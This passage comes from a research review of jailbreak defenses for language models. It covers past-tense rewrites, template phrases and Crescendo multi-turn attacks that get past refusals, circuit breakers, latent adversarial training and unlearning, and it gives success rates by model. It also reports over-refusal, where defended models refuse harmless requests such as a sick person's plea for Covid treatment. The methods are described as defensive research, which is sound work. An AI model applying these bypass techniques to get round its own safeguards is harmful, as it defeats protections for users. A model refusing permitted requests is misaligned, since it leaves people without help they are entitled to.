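Training data for refusals often repeat a few stock openings, and R2D2 uses a single fixed refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition makes refusals easier to disable for an attacker who has the model's weights. Earlier researchers had found that removing one direction from a model's activations often switched off its refusals, and Labunets asked why refusals of so many different harmful requests depended on one direction.

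His answer starts with the first token of the refusal. During training, each example pulls the model's final activations toward the vector that represents its target token. If every refusal starts with the same word, every example pulls the same way. He measures the concentration with the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along a single line, and increases as they spread over more directions. For the matrix of first tokens in a set of refusals, it has a simple form:

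stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1, the minimum, for a set with one opening and 16 for a set divided evenly among 16 openings. The model's other layers distort these values, so the formula describes the training targets, not the resulting activations. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open model, the activations behind refusals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, measured on 60 prompts per dataset.

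To test whether varied openings would help, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He stopped training each copy once it refused about 60% of the questions, so that the copies were comparable, and then removed the main refusal direction. The copies trained on more varied refusals had higher stable ranks and kept more of their refusals after the removal.

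The result gives developers something easy to try, but it is not yet a defense against jailbreaks. It covers one small model and one attack on activations. Labunets tested no jailbreak prompts on these copies and left for later work any attacks that remove several directions. He also estimated each refusal direction from the same prompts he used to test its removal, which favors the attacker. He doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defense.

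### Requests in a form that training left out

The narrowness discussed so far is in the answers, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment with grammatical tense concerns the requests. Their rewrites change the tense of each request but keep its subject, and they add no unreadable strings or elaborate framing, so a model that had learned to recognize harm should still refuse them.

The table shows the percentage of 100 requests that each model answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4. The two columns for rewrites allow up to 20 tries.

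| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

Repeated tries account for only part of this. A single past-tense rewrite succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 1% for the plain versions. The measured success rate also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. After 20 tries, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 53% with GPT-4 as the judge but 25% with a judge based on Llama 3 70B. With the Llama judge, GPT-4o's rate was 65%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion caution that many of the answers counted as harmful from OpenAI's o1 reasoning models were too general to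 be of much use.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the contrast with older attacks is still interesting. GCG strings that other researchers had optimized on a different model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewrites, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently defended the newer model against a well-known attack without making its refusals more general.

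Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the rewrites work because refusal training contains few examples like them. Their results fit this explanation, but the model could instead be giving far too much weight to tense, which is a valid clue to intent. In either case, the form of the request outweighs its content. Tense is a weak but real clue because questions about the past are often harmless, and historians and journalists ask them all the time. The summaries of o1's reasoning also suggest this second explanation. In them, the model acknowledged that a request might be harmful but often went on to answer because the request was historical.

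Refusal training does generalize across some changes of form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but need distinct representations for different tenses. If so, the gaps in refusal training depend on the model's internal representations and are hard to predict from which inputs look alike to people.

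They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, all paired with the same refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. To vary the share of refusals in the training data, they mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. The table shows ASR after up to 20 rewrites of each request, and over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the training mix | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
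|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples stopped the attack, even on requests that were not in the training set. (The 2% in the fourth row is a single request.) This is good evidence that missing data caused much of the failure. However, the smallest share of refusal examples that brought the ASR to zero also raised over-refusal from 3% to 22%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve this trade-off.

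Fine-tuning has the same weakness as the original training. The experiment tested the fine-tuned models only on plain requests and past-tense rewrites, so it doesn't show whether they learned to refuse harmful requests in any form or only in one more form. A developer who patches a model against each form as it becomes known will end up with one that scores well on all the published forms but may still fail on new ones.

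### WildJailbreak and the limits of variety

Developers can also collect many forms of attack in advance instead of adding them one at a time. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched records of real chatbot conversations for jailbreak tactics that users had tried, and sorted them into about 5,700 clusters. A language model then combined tactics from different clusters to rewrite harmful requests. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

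WildJailbreak contains plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble each of them. The harmless requests are as important to the method as the harmful ones. If every elaborate role-play in a dataset hides a harmful request, a model can learn to refuse all role-play. When the dataset also includes harmless role-plays, the style no longer predicts the label, and the model has to use some other feature. As with the toy classifier, adding more attacks alone could not have this effect.

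Jiang and colleagues reported that models trained on this mixture handled both plain requests and jailbreaks without much over-refusal and lost little or none of their general ability. The variety therefore broadened coverage with less over-refusal and loss of ability than narrow refusal data usually causes. However, the data covers only tactics that users had already tried, as rewritten by one language model.

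Later work shows how a shortcut can survive such training. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as verb, pronoun, verb. Different kinds of training data use different templates, so a model can learn to infer the kind of task from a prompt's grammar and rely too little on the prompt's meaning.

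Shaib and colleagues first showed this under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 simple factual examples in which each subject area had its own template. On prompts that used the usual template for their area, the models were right 92% to 94% of the time. With a template borrowed from another area, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%. When the researchers kept the usual template but replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. Larger models were no less dependent on the template.

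The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 7B Instruct include part of WildJailbreak, which contains many refusals, and sets of reasoning exercises, which contain none. Shaib and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and put a phrase typical of the reasoning exercises before each one. The model's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they put the phrase after the request instead, the rate fell to 12.9%.

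Such a striking effect from a harmless phrase suggests that the model had learned where refusals belong as well as what they are for. But grammar can't fully explain the effect, because when the researchers replaced words in the phrase with synonyms, leaving the template intact, the refusal rate only fell to 35.7%. Most of the effect seems to have come from the exact words. A phrase typical of mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate from 39.9% to 48.1% when placed before the request and to 65.2% when placed after it.

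Two other details limit the conclusion. A reply that isn't a refusal need not be harmful, so these figures can't be read as attack success rates. The model also refused only 40% of the requests to begin with, even though some of its training data came from the same dataset. Shaib and colleagues also saw signs of template dependence in GPT-4o and Llama 4, but they call those results speculative because they don't know what data the developers used.

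The shortcut came from how the jailbreaks in the safety data related to the rest of the training set, which contained whole styles of prompt that never led to a refusal. The jailbreaks themselves had nothing wrong with them, so a developer who improved only the safety data would not have found the problem.

### Consistency training on one attack's rewrites

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a jailbreak as it would have answered the plain request inside it, whereas the methods above specify what a refusal looks like. Most chat models already refuse plain harmful requests, so each model's own responses to those requests can serve as its training targets.

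The simple version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records a model's answers to the plain requests and fine-tunes it to give those answers to the jailbreaks. This is refusal fine-tuning with homemade refusals. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed answers encourage a model to memorize the surface of its training data. Their alternative, OPCT, lets the model write a new answer y to the jailbreak x̃ at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the plain request x and scores the same answer token by token:

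δ_t = log p_student(y_t | x̃, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

If the student begins to comply, it produces tokens that are likely under the student but very unlikely under a teacher that refuses. The score δ_t is then large, and training makes those tokens less likely. Because the student writes the answers, training also corrects it partway through harmful answers it has started, which ordinary refusal data don't cover.

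Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests with PAIR-style jailbreaks, then tested them on 100 other requests. The first test used a fixed jailbreak for each request. For the second, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each adaptive attacker practiced on 15 of the test requests, and the researchers measured its success on 83 others, with eight sessions of up to five attempts each. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in both tests and the models' scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all in percent.

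| Model and training | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attacker | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 31.6 | 95 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0.0 | 16.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 37.8 | 100 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 0.0 | 1.2 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36.2 | 94 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
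| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 1.1 | 0.0 | 88.4 |

The figures here for BCT under adaptive attack come from the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The abstract and main text give different figures.

BCT and OPCT perform almost identically on fixed jailbreaks, but their results differ against the adaptive attacker on the two Qwen models. It broke BCT on 12.0% and 16.9% of requests and OPCT on at most one request out of 83. The same kind of attacker broke the untrained models nearly every time. An answer counted as harmful only if it scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these rates leave out partial successes.

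The mathematics scores show why ASR should be reported with a measure of capability. No attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-20b after BCT, but the training damaged the model so badly that it could solve only 6.8% of the problems. OPCT avoided this collapse, but it still lowered Qwen3-8B's score by more than 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title.

Han and colleagues state that all their fixed jailbreaks are role-play and scenario prompts in the style of PAIR, with no appended strings, ciphers or other families. The adaptive attacker could try other styles, but its prompt in every round included examples of successful jailbreaks, which at first all came from the PAIR set, so it probably searched mainly for similar prompts. In terms of the min-max objective, OPCT generates new answers at every step but keeps the attacks the same, and during evaluation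 the attacker searches harder within roughly the same set A.

The experiment therefore supports the claims that OPCT generalizes to new requests and withstands a determined search for attacks similar to those it was trained on. It does not show how OPCT would perform against a held-out family of attacks. R2D2 had also done very well on newly optimized attacks of the kind it was trained on, and its weakness became visible only when researchers tried other kinds.

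## Circuit breakers and other activation-level defenses

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the attacks its search can produce. Activation-level defenses are meant to avoid relying on a chosen set of attacks. Jailbreaks vary widely, but every successful one ends with the model writing something harmful. If a model's activations are recognizably different when it writes harmful text, a defense could act on them regardless of which attack was used.

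Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the activations behind a harmful answer are independent of the attack that elicited it, so developers training circuit breakers need good examples of harmful content but no examples of attacks. How well the method generalizes depends on that independence, which later experiments give reason to doubt.

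### How representation rerouting works

Representation rerouting (RR) starts with two copies of a chat model, freezes one, and trains the other. Training makes the second copy's activations diverge from the frozen copy's on harmful text but keeps them close on other text.

Circuit breaker training uses two datasets. The harmful set, which Zou and colleagues call the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look harmful and, for Llama 3, some refusals.

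At each step, both copies process examples from both sets. On the harmful set, training minimizes

rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of old and new activations)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of how large the numbers are. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so training doesn't push the similarity below 0. Suppose the old activations are (3, 4), although real activations have thousands of numbers. If the new ones are (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and training keeps lowering it. If they are (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and training stops lowering it.

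On the retain set, training minimizes the distance between the two lists:

retain loss = ‖old activations − new activations‖

The total loss gradually shifts weight from the first goal to the second:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall strength. The rerouting loss has almost all the weight at first, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues used 150 steps with α = 10 and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2.

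The rerouting loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. The later layers receive activations at right angles to the ones they would normally use, so the model often writes gibberish, as the red-teamers in the Scale AI study noticed. Zou and colleagues suggested rerouting toward a refusal or an end-of-text marker but left that for later work.

Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so text that begins with such a request may not produce the activations that representation rerouting (RR) is meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers with the requests removed to the training data, which lowered the attack success rate in their tests. In the other examples, they applied the rerouting loss to the request as well as the answer. The model can therefore learn to react to the wording of a request before it writes anything, even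 though the stated aim is to interrupt harmful answers.

### The claim of generalization to unforeseen attacks

Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench requests with a wide range of attacks and claimed that it generalizes to attacks not used in training. The table shows ASR in percent for two models with and without RR, and for R2D2, the Mistral model trained against GCG.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Llama 3 + RR | Mistral | Mistral + RR | R2D2 |
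|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Manual | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Multilingual | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Prefill | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
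| Activation steering | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |

RR lowered the average for Llama 3 from 38.1% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of 90%. The model's scores on standard benchmarks barely dropped. For example, its score on MT-Bench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, went from 8.05 to 8.00.

The average combines very different tests. One row has no jailbreak. In three others, the attacker controls the beginning of the answer or the model's internals, and these three account for two thirds of the undefended Llama's average. In the remaining six, the attacker changes only the text of the prompt, and the average over those rows falls from 18.7% to 2.6%, still a reduction of 86%.

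The comparison with R2D2 supports the claim that RR generalizes more broadly. The Mistral version of RR did better than R2D2, often by a wide margin, on everything except GCG and translated requests, where R2D2 did better.

On both models, RR was weaker against PAIR, which adapts to the target's replies, than against any other prompt-based attack. On Llama 3, it reduced PAIR's success rate by only 60%. None of the manual attacks, a fixed set of human-written prompts, worked on Llama 3 with RR. Live red-teamers later broke the same defense on 51.7% of requests, so its success against old human jailbreaks was a poor predictor of how it would perform against people.

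Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler defense that reads the activations without changing them. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on the same two datasets and stopped the model's answer whenever a probe flagged a token as harmful. Across five of the tests in the table, the better probe lowered Llama 3's average ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, and RR lowered it to 3.1%. This probe and RR caused the same over-refusal on a sample of everyday requests. The attackers in these tests did not know about the probe or optimize against it, so attackers who did would probably succeed more than 6.8% of the time.

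### What the training data contained

Later researchers describe RR's training data in conflicting ways. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attack broke circuit breakers on every HarmBench request, classify RR as training against existing attacks. They say it generates adversarial examples with heuristics and optimization, then trains on them.

The classification by Nasr and colleagues is wrong as a description of RR's training data. According to the original paper, Zou and colleagues prompted an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and harmful answers across many categories. They describe no jailbreaks in this set and no optimization of prompts. The answers without requests are closest to jailbreaks, because they imitate the situation after a jailbreak has succeeded, but they don't contain an attack.

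Attacks also influenced the defense through its hyperparameters, which Zou and colleagues chose using static attacks from HarmBench's validation set. Some attack families that count as unseen in the results may therefore have helped to select the settings, even if RR never trained on them. This probably explains only a small part of RR's good results, since it has few settings and the researchers tuned them on different requests from the ones in the final test.

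RR can also overfit to the kinds of harmful content in its training data. Zou and colleagues split their harmful set into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its resistance to other categories depended largely on how similar they were to its training data. A model trained on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, generalized better than one trained only on cybercrime. Developers who use RR therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harm they want to prevent, even though they no longer have to anticipate every attack.

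To keep the test fair, Zou and colleagues removed training examples that shared too much wording with HarmBench requests. Their filter used BLEU, a score based on overlapping sequences of words, so it could miss paraphrases. One language model also wrote all the harmful examples, in a short format. A model trained with RR could therefore have learned to detect some feature of that writing style instead of harmful content, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

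### Over-refusal and the embedding attack

Two critiques appeared within months of the method's publication, one of them about over-refusal. Zou and colleagues had measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama 3 refused 2.2% of them without RR and 6.2% with it. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6%.

Thompson and Sklar (2024) ran the same models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate rose from 4% for Llama 3 to 38.5% with RR. They found that the RR model often reacted to a single alarming word. In one case, it refused a sick person's request for help getting Covid treatment because the person mentioned not wanting to break the law.

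Other researchers questioned how much this mattered. Some of the refused prompts sound suspicious enough that a developer might not mind the model refusing them. RR also refuses harmful requests in French and ones that contain no obvious trigger words, so it must have learned more than a list of words. Thompson and Sklar reran the WildChat test and got numbers similar to the original ones. They concluded that the two benchmarks measure different things, since few everyday requests are close to the border between harmless and harmful.

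OR-Bench seems the more informative of the two for judging a jailbreak defense, because a defense can lower its ASR by refusing more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. RR's retain set already included such prompts from the XSTest dataset, but RR evidently did not generalize from them to the ones in OR-Bench. It therefore has a generalization gap on harmless prompts as well as on attacks.

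Thompson and Sklar also found that GCG worked better against RR when they changed the opening it tried to elicit from the model. Critics objected that they had tuned and tested this change on a single request, which can't show how much harder RR makes an attacker's job. Thompson and Sklar replied that a claim of robustness concerns the worst case, so even one easy failure is informative. One failure is enough to refute a claim that the defense always works, but it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. Thompson and Sklar still regarded circuit breakers as a major step forward.

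Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, challenged the low success rate reported for input embedding attacks on RR. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. An embedding attack optimizes those numbers directly, without finding real words that produce them, and requires the model's weights. Schwinn and Geisler were suspicious of the low rate because attacks with this much freedom normally succeed every time in other areas of machine learning.

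The table shows ASR in percent as they strengthened the attack.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral + RR | Llama 3 + RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original test by Zou and colleagues | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better optimizer and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The stronger attack also succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2 and two other models without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler say that the vulnerability is not unique to RR and that the attack is unrealistic against a closed model, whose users can only send text. Zou and colleagues had also called it an unrealistically strong threat.

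The result is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, because an attack that breaks every model tested can't show whether RR learned a shortcut. It does show that the original embedding test was too easy and that RR offers little protection once an attacker has the weights, but not how RR will do against new attacks made of ordinary text.

Repeated tries don't always completely erase the benefit of RR. Hughes, who has worked on attacks that resample many variations of a prompt, noted "some evidence" that circuit breaking slightly changed how fast success grows with the number of tries. In an earlier study, adversarial training on attacks had only lowered the starting success rate. An attacker can overcome a lower starting rate by multiplying the number of tries by a fixed factor, so a change in the growth rate would be more valuable.

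### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on activations, but it keeps the min-max structure of ordinary adversarial training. It searches for a small change to the activations that breaks the model, rather than a prompt that does. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents the version that the human red-teamers later tested.

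Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Let δ be the change to the activations. In simplified form, training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the model fixed and find the δ, no larger than a limit ε, that minimizes −log p_θ(h | x, δ).
2. Keep δ fixed and update the weights θ to minimize −log p_θ(r | x, δ).

Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) has two steps. The first changes the model's activations to make a particular harmful answer as likely as possible, and the second trains the model to refuse despite those changes. They changed the activations at four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Older, untargeted versions of LAT only steered the model away from the desired answer. In the group's tests, untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks and much worse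 against others.

The argument for LAT is that activations represent ideas more abstractly than words do. Many differently worded jailbreaks might disturb the activations in similar ways, so one search over activations could replace many searches over prompts. On Llama 2, training that included LAT also took less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as R2D2, and the resulting model did as well or better on all but one measure.

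Language models generated all the training text. Mistral 7B wrote the requests, starting from examples in AdvBench, Zephyr 7B wrote the harmful answers, and Llama 2 wrote the refusals. As with RR, the dataset contained no jailbreaks. The table shows ASR in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column also includes a related form of adversarial training on the input embeddings, so it does not isolate the effect of LAT.

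| Attack | No extra training | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefill | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone seems to have made Llama 3 more vulnerable to PAIR, and adding LAT reversed this. The absolute numbers are uncertain because the automatic grader made many mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the jailbreaks it counted as successful had actually failed. The defended model scored 2.5 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones.

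Better evidence that LAT generalizes to inputs not used in its training comes from backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models without using the triggers. DPO alone had little effect on most of the backdoors, but DPO with LAT removed all five.

A trigger of a word or two may be easier for LAT to handle than a conversation, though. In the min-max objective, LAT's set of attacks A contains every change of size ε or less to the activations of a plain request. A short trigger might have an effect of about that size. A long conversation adds many new tokens and changes the context of the final request, and its effect may exceed ε. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values, and they report that ε, the choice of layers and the dataset all influenced the results.

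They also found working jailbreaks by hand, although they describe the Llama 3 model as relatively hard to break. Professional red-teamers later succeeded on 75.4% of requests. Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimizes attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kind of attack it optimizes. LAT does optimize attacks during training, and its record fits their argument, because it did well against optimized strings but badly against people in conversation.

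### Crescendo against circuit breakers

Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack missing from the Scale AI study, uses a series of harmless-looking questions, each building on the model's previous answers. A person or another language model can carry it out without access to the weights. Because no single message has to state the goal, Crescendo directly tests whether circuit breakers recognize harmful content or only harmful-looking exchanges. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so it does not cover Crescendo.

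Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran this test in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using the 20 automated attacks per goal mentioned earlier. Each attack could last up to ten turns, and the attacking model could go back and revise a message up to ten times.

The Crescendo attacks succeeded in 64.2% of trials on the undefended model and 54.2% on the RR model. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast the 54.2% with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues reported for single-turn attacks. That 50-point difference overstates the generalization gap because the two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries. A fairer comparison is between the defended and undefended models within each study. RR cut the average success rate by 90% in Zou and colleagues' tests and by about 16% against Crescendo.

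Most of this smaller benefit came from two of the ten goals. The success rate fell by 48 points for a goal involving an incendiary weapon and by 30 points for one promoting self-harm. Across the other eight goals, the simple average fell only from 64% to 59%, and the rate for one goal rose. The published percentages don't correspond to 20 scored trials per goal, so some trials must have dropped out. With samples this small, differences of a few points for a single goal mean little.

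### How context changes the activations

To find out why RR failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the activations during successful attacks. They recorded activations at every answer token for 2,400 prompt-answer pairs from RR's harmful set and 2,400 from its retain set, then trained a probe to tell which set each token came from. The probe for the RR model was 99.9% accurate on held-out single-turn data.

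The probe's reported accuracy is probably a little too high. The data was split by token, so tokens from one answer could end up in both the training and the test data. The probe may have scored well partly because it had been trained on other tokens from the same answers. Its accuracy on entirely new answers could be lower, although the two sets do look clearly separate when plotted.

The main experiment used five Crescendo conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues conducted by hand to be sure that they had succeeded against the RR model. They kept the final harmful answer identical and varied how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. The probe generally labeled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when they included more of the conversation. In most cases, the number dropped sharply as soon as they included one earlier exchange. With the whole conversation included,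 the answer looked more like the retain set than the harmful set. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose considerably.

This is evidence against the independence that Zou and colleagues assumed. A language model computes the activations for each token from all the text before it, so the same harmful sentence can have different activations in different contexts. RR trained the model to reroute the activations that harmful answers have when they stand alone or follow a short, openly harmful request. A harmful answer at the end of an innocent-looking conversation doesn't produce those activations reliably enough to trigger the defense.

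The number of turns seems to matter less than the content of the conversation. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each whole conversation into a single message, the probe's results were nearly identical, and the attack still worked for four of the five goals. Ha and colleagues likewise found that many human multi-turn jailbreaks work when condensed into one message. RR's weakness is therefore not just that its training lacked markers for a second or third turn. Pasting in the whole conversation is not a practical attack, however, because the attacker would have to supply the model's earlier answers.

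Bullwinkel and colleagues then tested whether the model's own earlier answers were responsible by hiding them from the final answer. For some goals, the probe labeled more of the final answer as harmful. For others, the change was much smaller, and they suspect that the attacker's messages had most of the influence there.

A probe's label isn't the same as the model's own concept of harm, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The probe learned to distinguish two datasets, which differ in many ways besides harmfulness. This caveat matters less for explaining RR's failure, because RR learned from the same two datasets. If the probe places Crescendo answers on the retain side because of style or context, RR may well leave them unchanged for the same reason. This would also fit the over-refusal on OR-Bench, where alarming words in a harmless request triggered the defense. In both cases, RR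 may be relying too much on how threatening the surrounding text looks.

The probe study covers only five conversations, all of them successful attacks, with no failed attempts for comparison. If the probe also classified failed Crescendo attacks as harmless, the harmless-looking activations could not explain why the others succeeded. The original Llama model showed the same pattern, so circuit breakers did not create it.

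Other work suggests that the effect is not limited to those five conversations. *GRAF* (2025), which introduces another multi-turn attack, examined activations for all of HarmBench and found that adding dialogue history moved the activations for harmful requests slightly closer to those for harmless ones. This finding concerns requests, not answers. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) reports that circuit breakers greatly reduced the success of optimized attacks and did well against TAP, but were inadequate when an attacker spread a harmful purpose over several turns.

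## Unlearning of hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, whereas circuit breakers leave it in place. The Scale AI study also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

RMU can overfit to the topic, vocabulary and format of the texts that define what the model should forget, but not to a family of attacks, because its training data contain no jailbreaks.

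### How RMU works

RMU uses two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. For biosecurity, the forget texts are scientific papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, they are passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain texts, which represent what the model should keep, are Wikipedia articles. Li, Pan and colleagues also collected harmless texts about biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts. Similar texts risked reteaching the model what it had unlearned.

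Like representation rerouting, RMU trains one copy of a model and compares it with a frozen copy. Let a_new(t) and a_old(t) be the two copies' activations at token t in one chosen layer. Training minimizes

forget loss = average over tokens in the forget texts of ‖a_new(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens in the retain texts of ‖a_new(t) − a_old(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

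Here u is a random unit vector, drawn once and then fixed, and c sets how far the activations should move along it. The forget loss pulls the activations for all forget texts toward the same long, meaningless vector, which the later layers can't use. The retain loss has the same purpose as in representation rerouting, and α scales it. Training changes the weights of only three layers.

Neither loss refers to any particular fact. A model can do well on both by detecting text that resembles the forget texts and scrambling its activations from then on, while its other layers still store the facts. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it."

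### How researchers measure success

The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark published with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge, and left out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. Successful unlearning brings a model's WMDP score near that level without lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

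The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RMU on three open models.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Some damage doesn't show in the MMLU averages. Zephyr maintained its scores on college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, and Li, Pan and colleagues say that RMU removed introductory knowledge of both subjects. Overfitting to topic and vocabulary would cause this kind of loss on harmless questions, since an elementary virology question shares many words with the forget texts.

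RMU remains hard to beat on these measures. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports 29% accuracy for RMU on WMDP biology, with 55% of general questions answered correctly, compared with 44% to 48% for most other methods it tests. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting.

A low WMDP score is less informative when the training texts are close to the test. RMU's biology forget texts are papers that the question writers used, although RMU never trained on the questions themselves. *EvoMU* (2026) uses WMDP's biology questions as its forget set, then measures forgetting by the fall in accuracy on WMDP biology. A model could score well on this measure by learning to fail at questions in this format.

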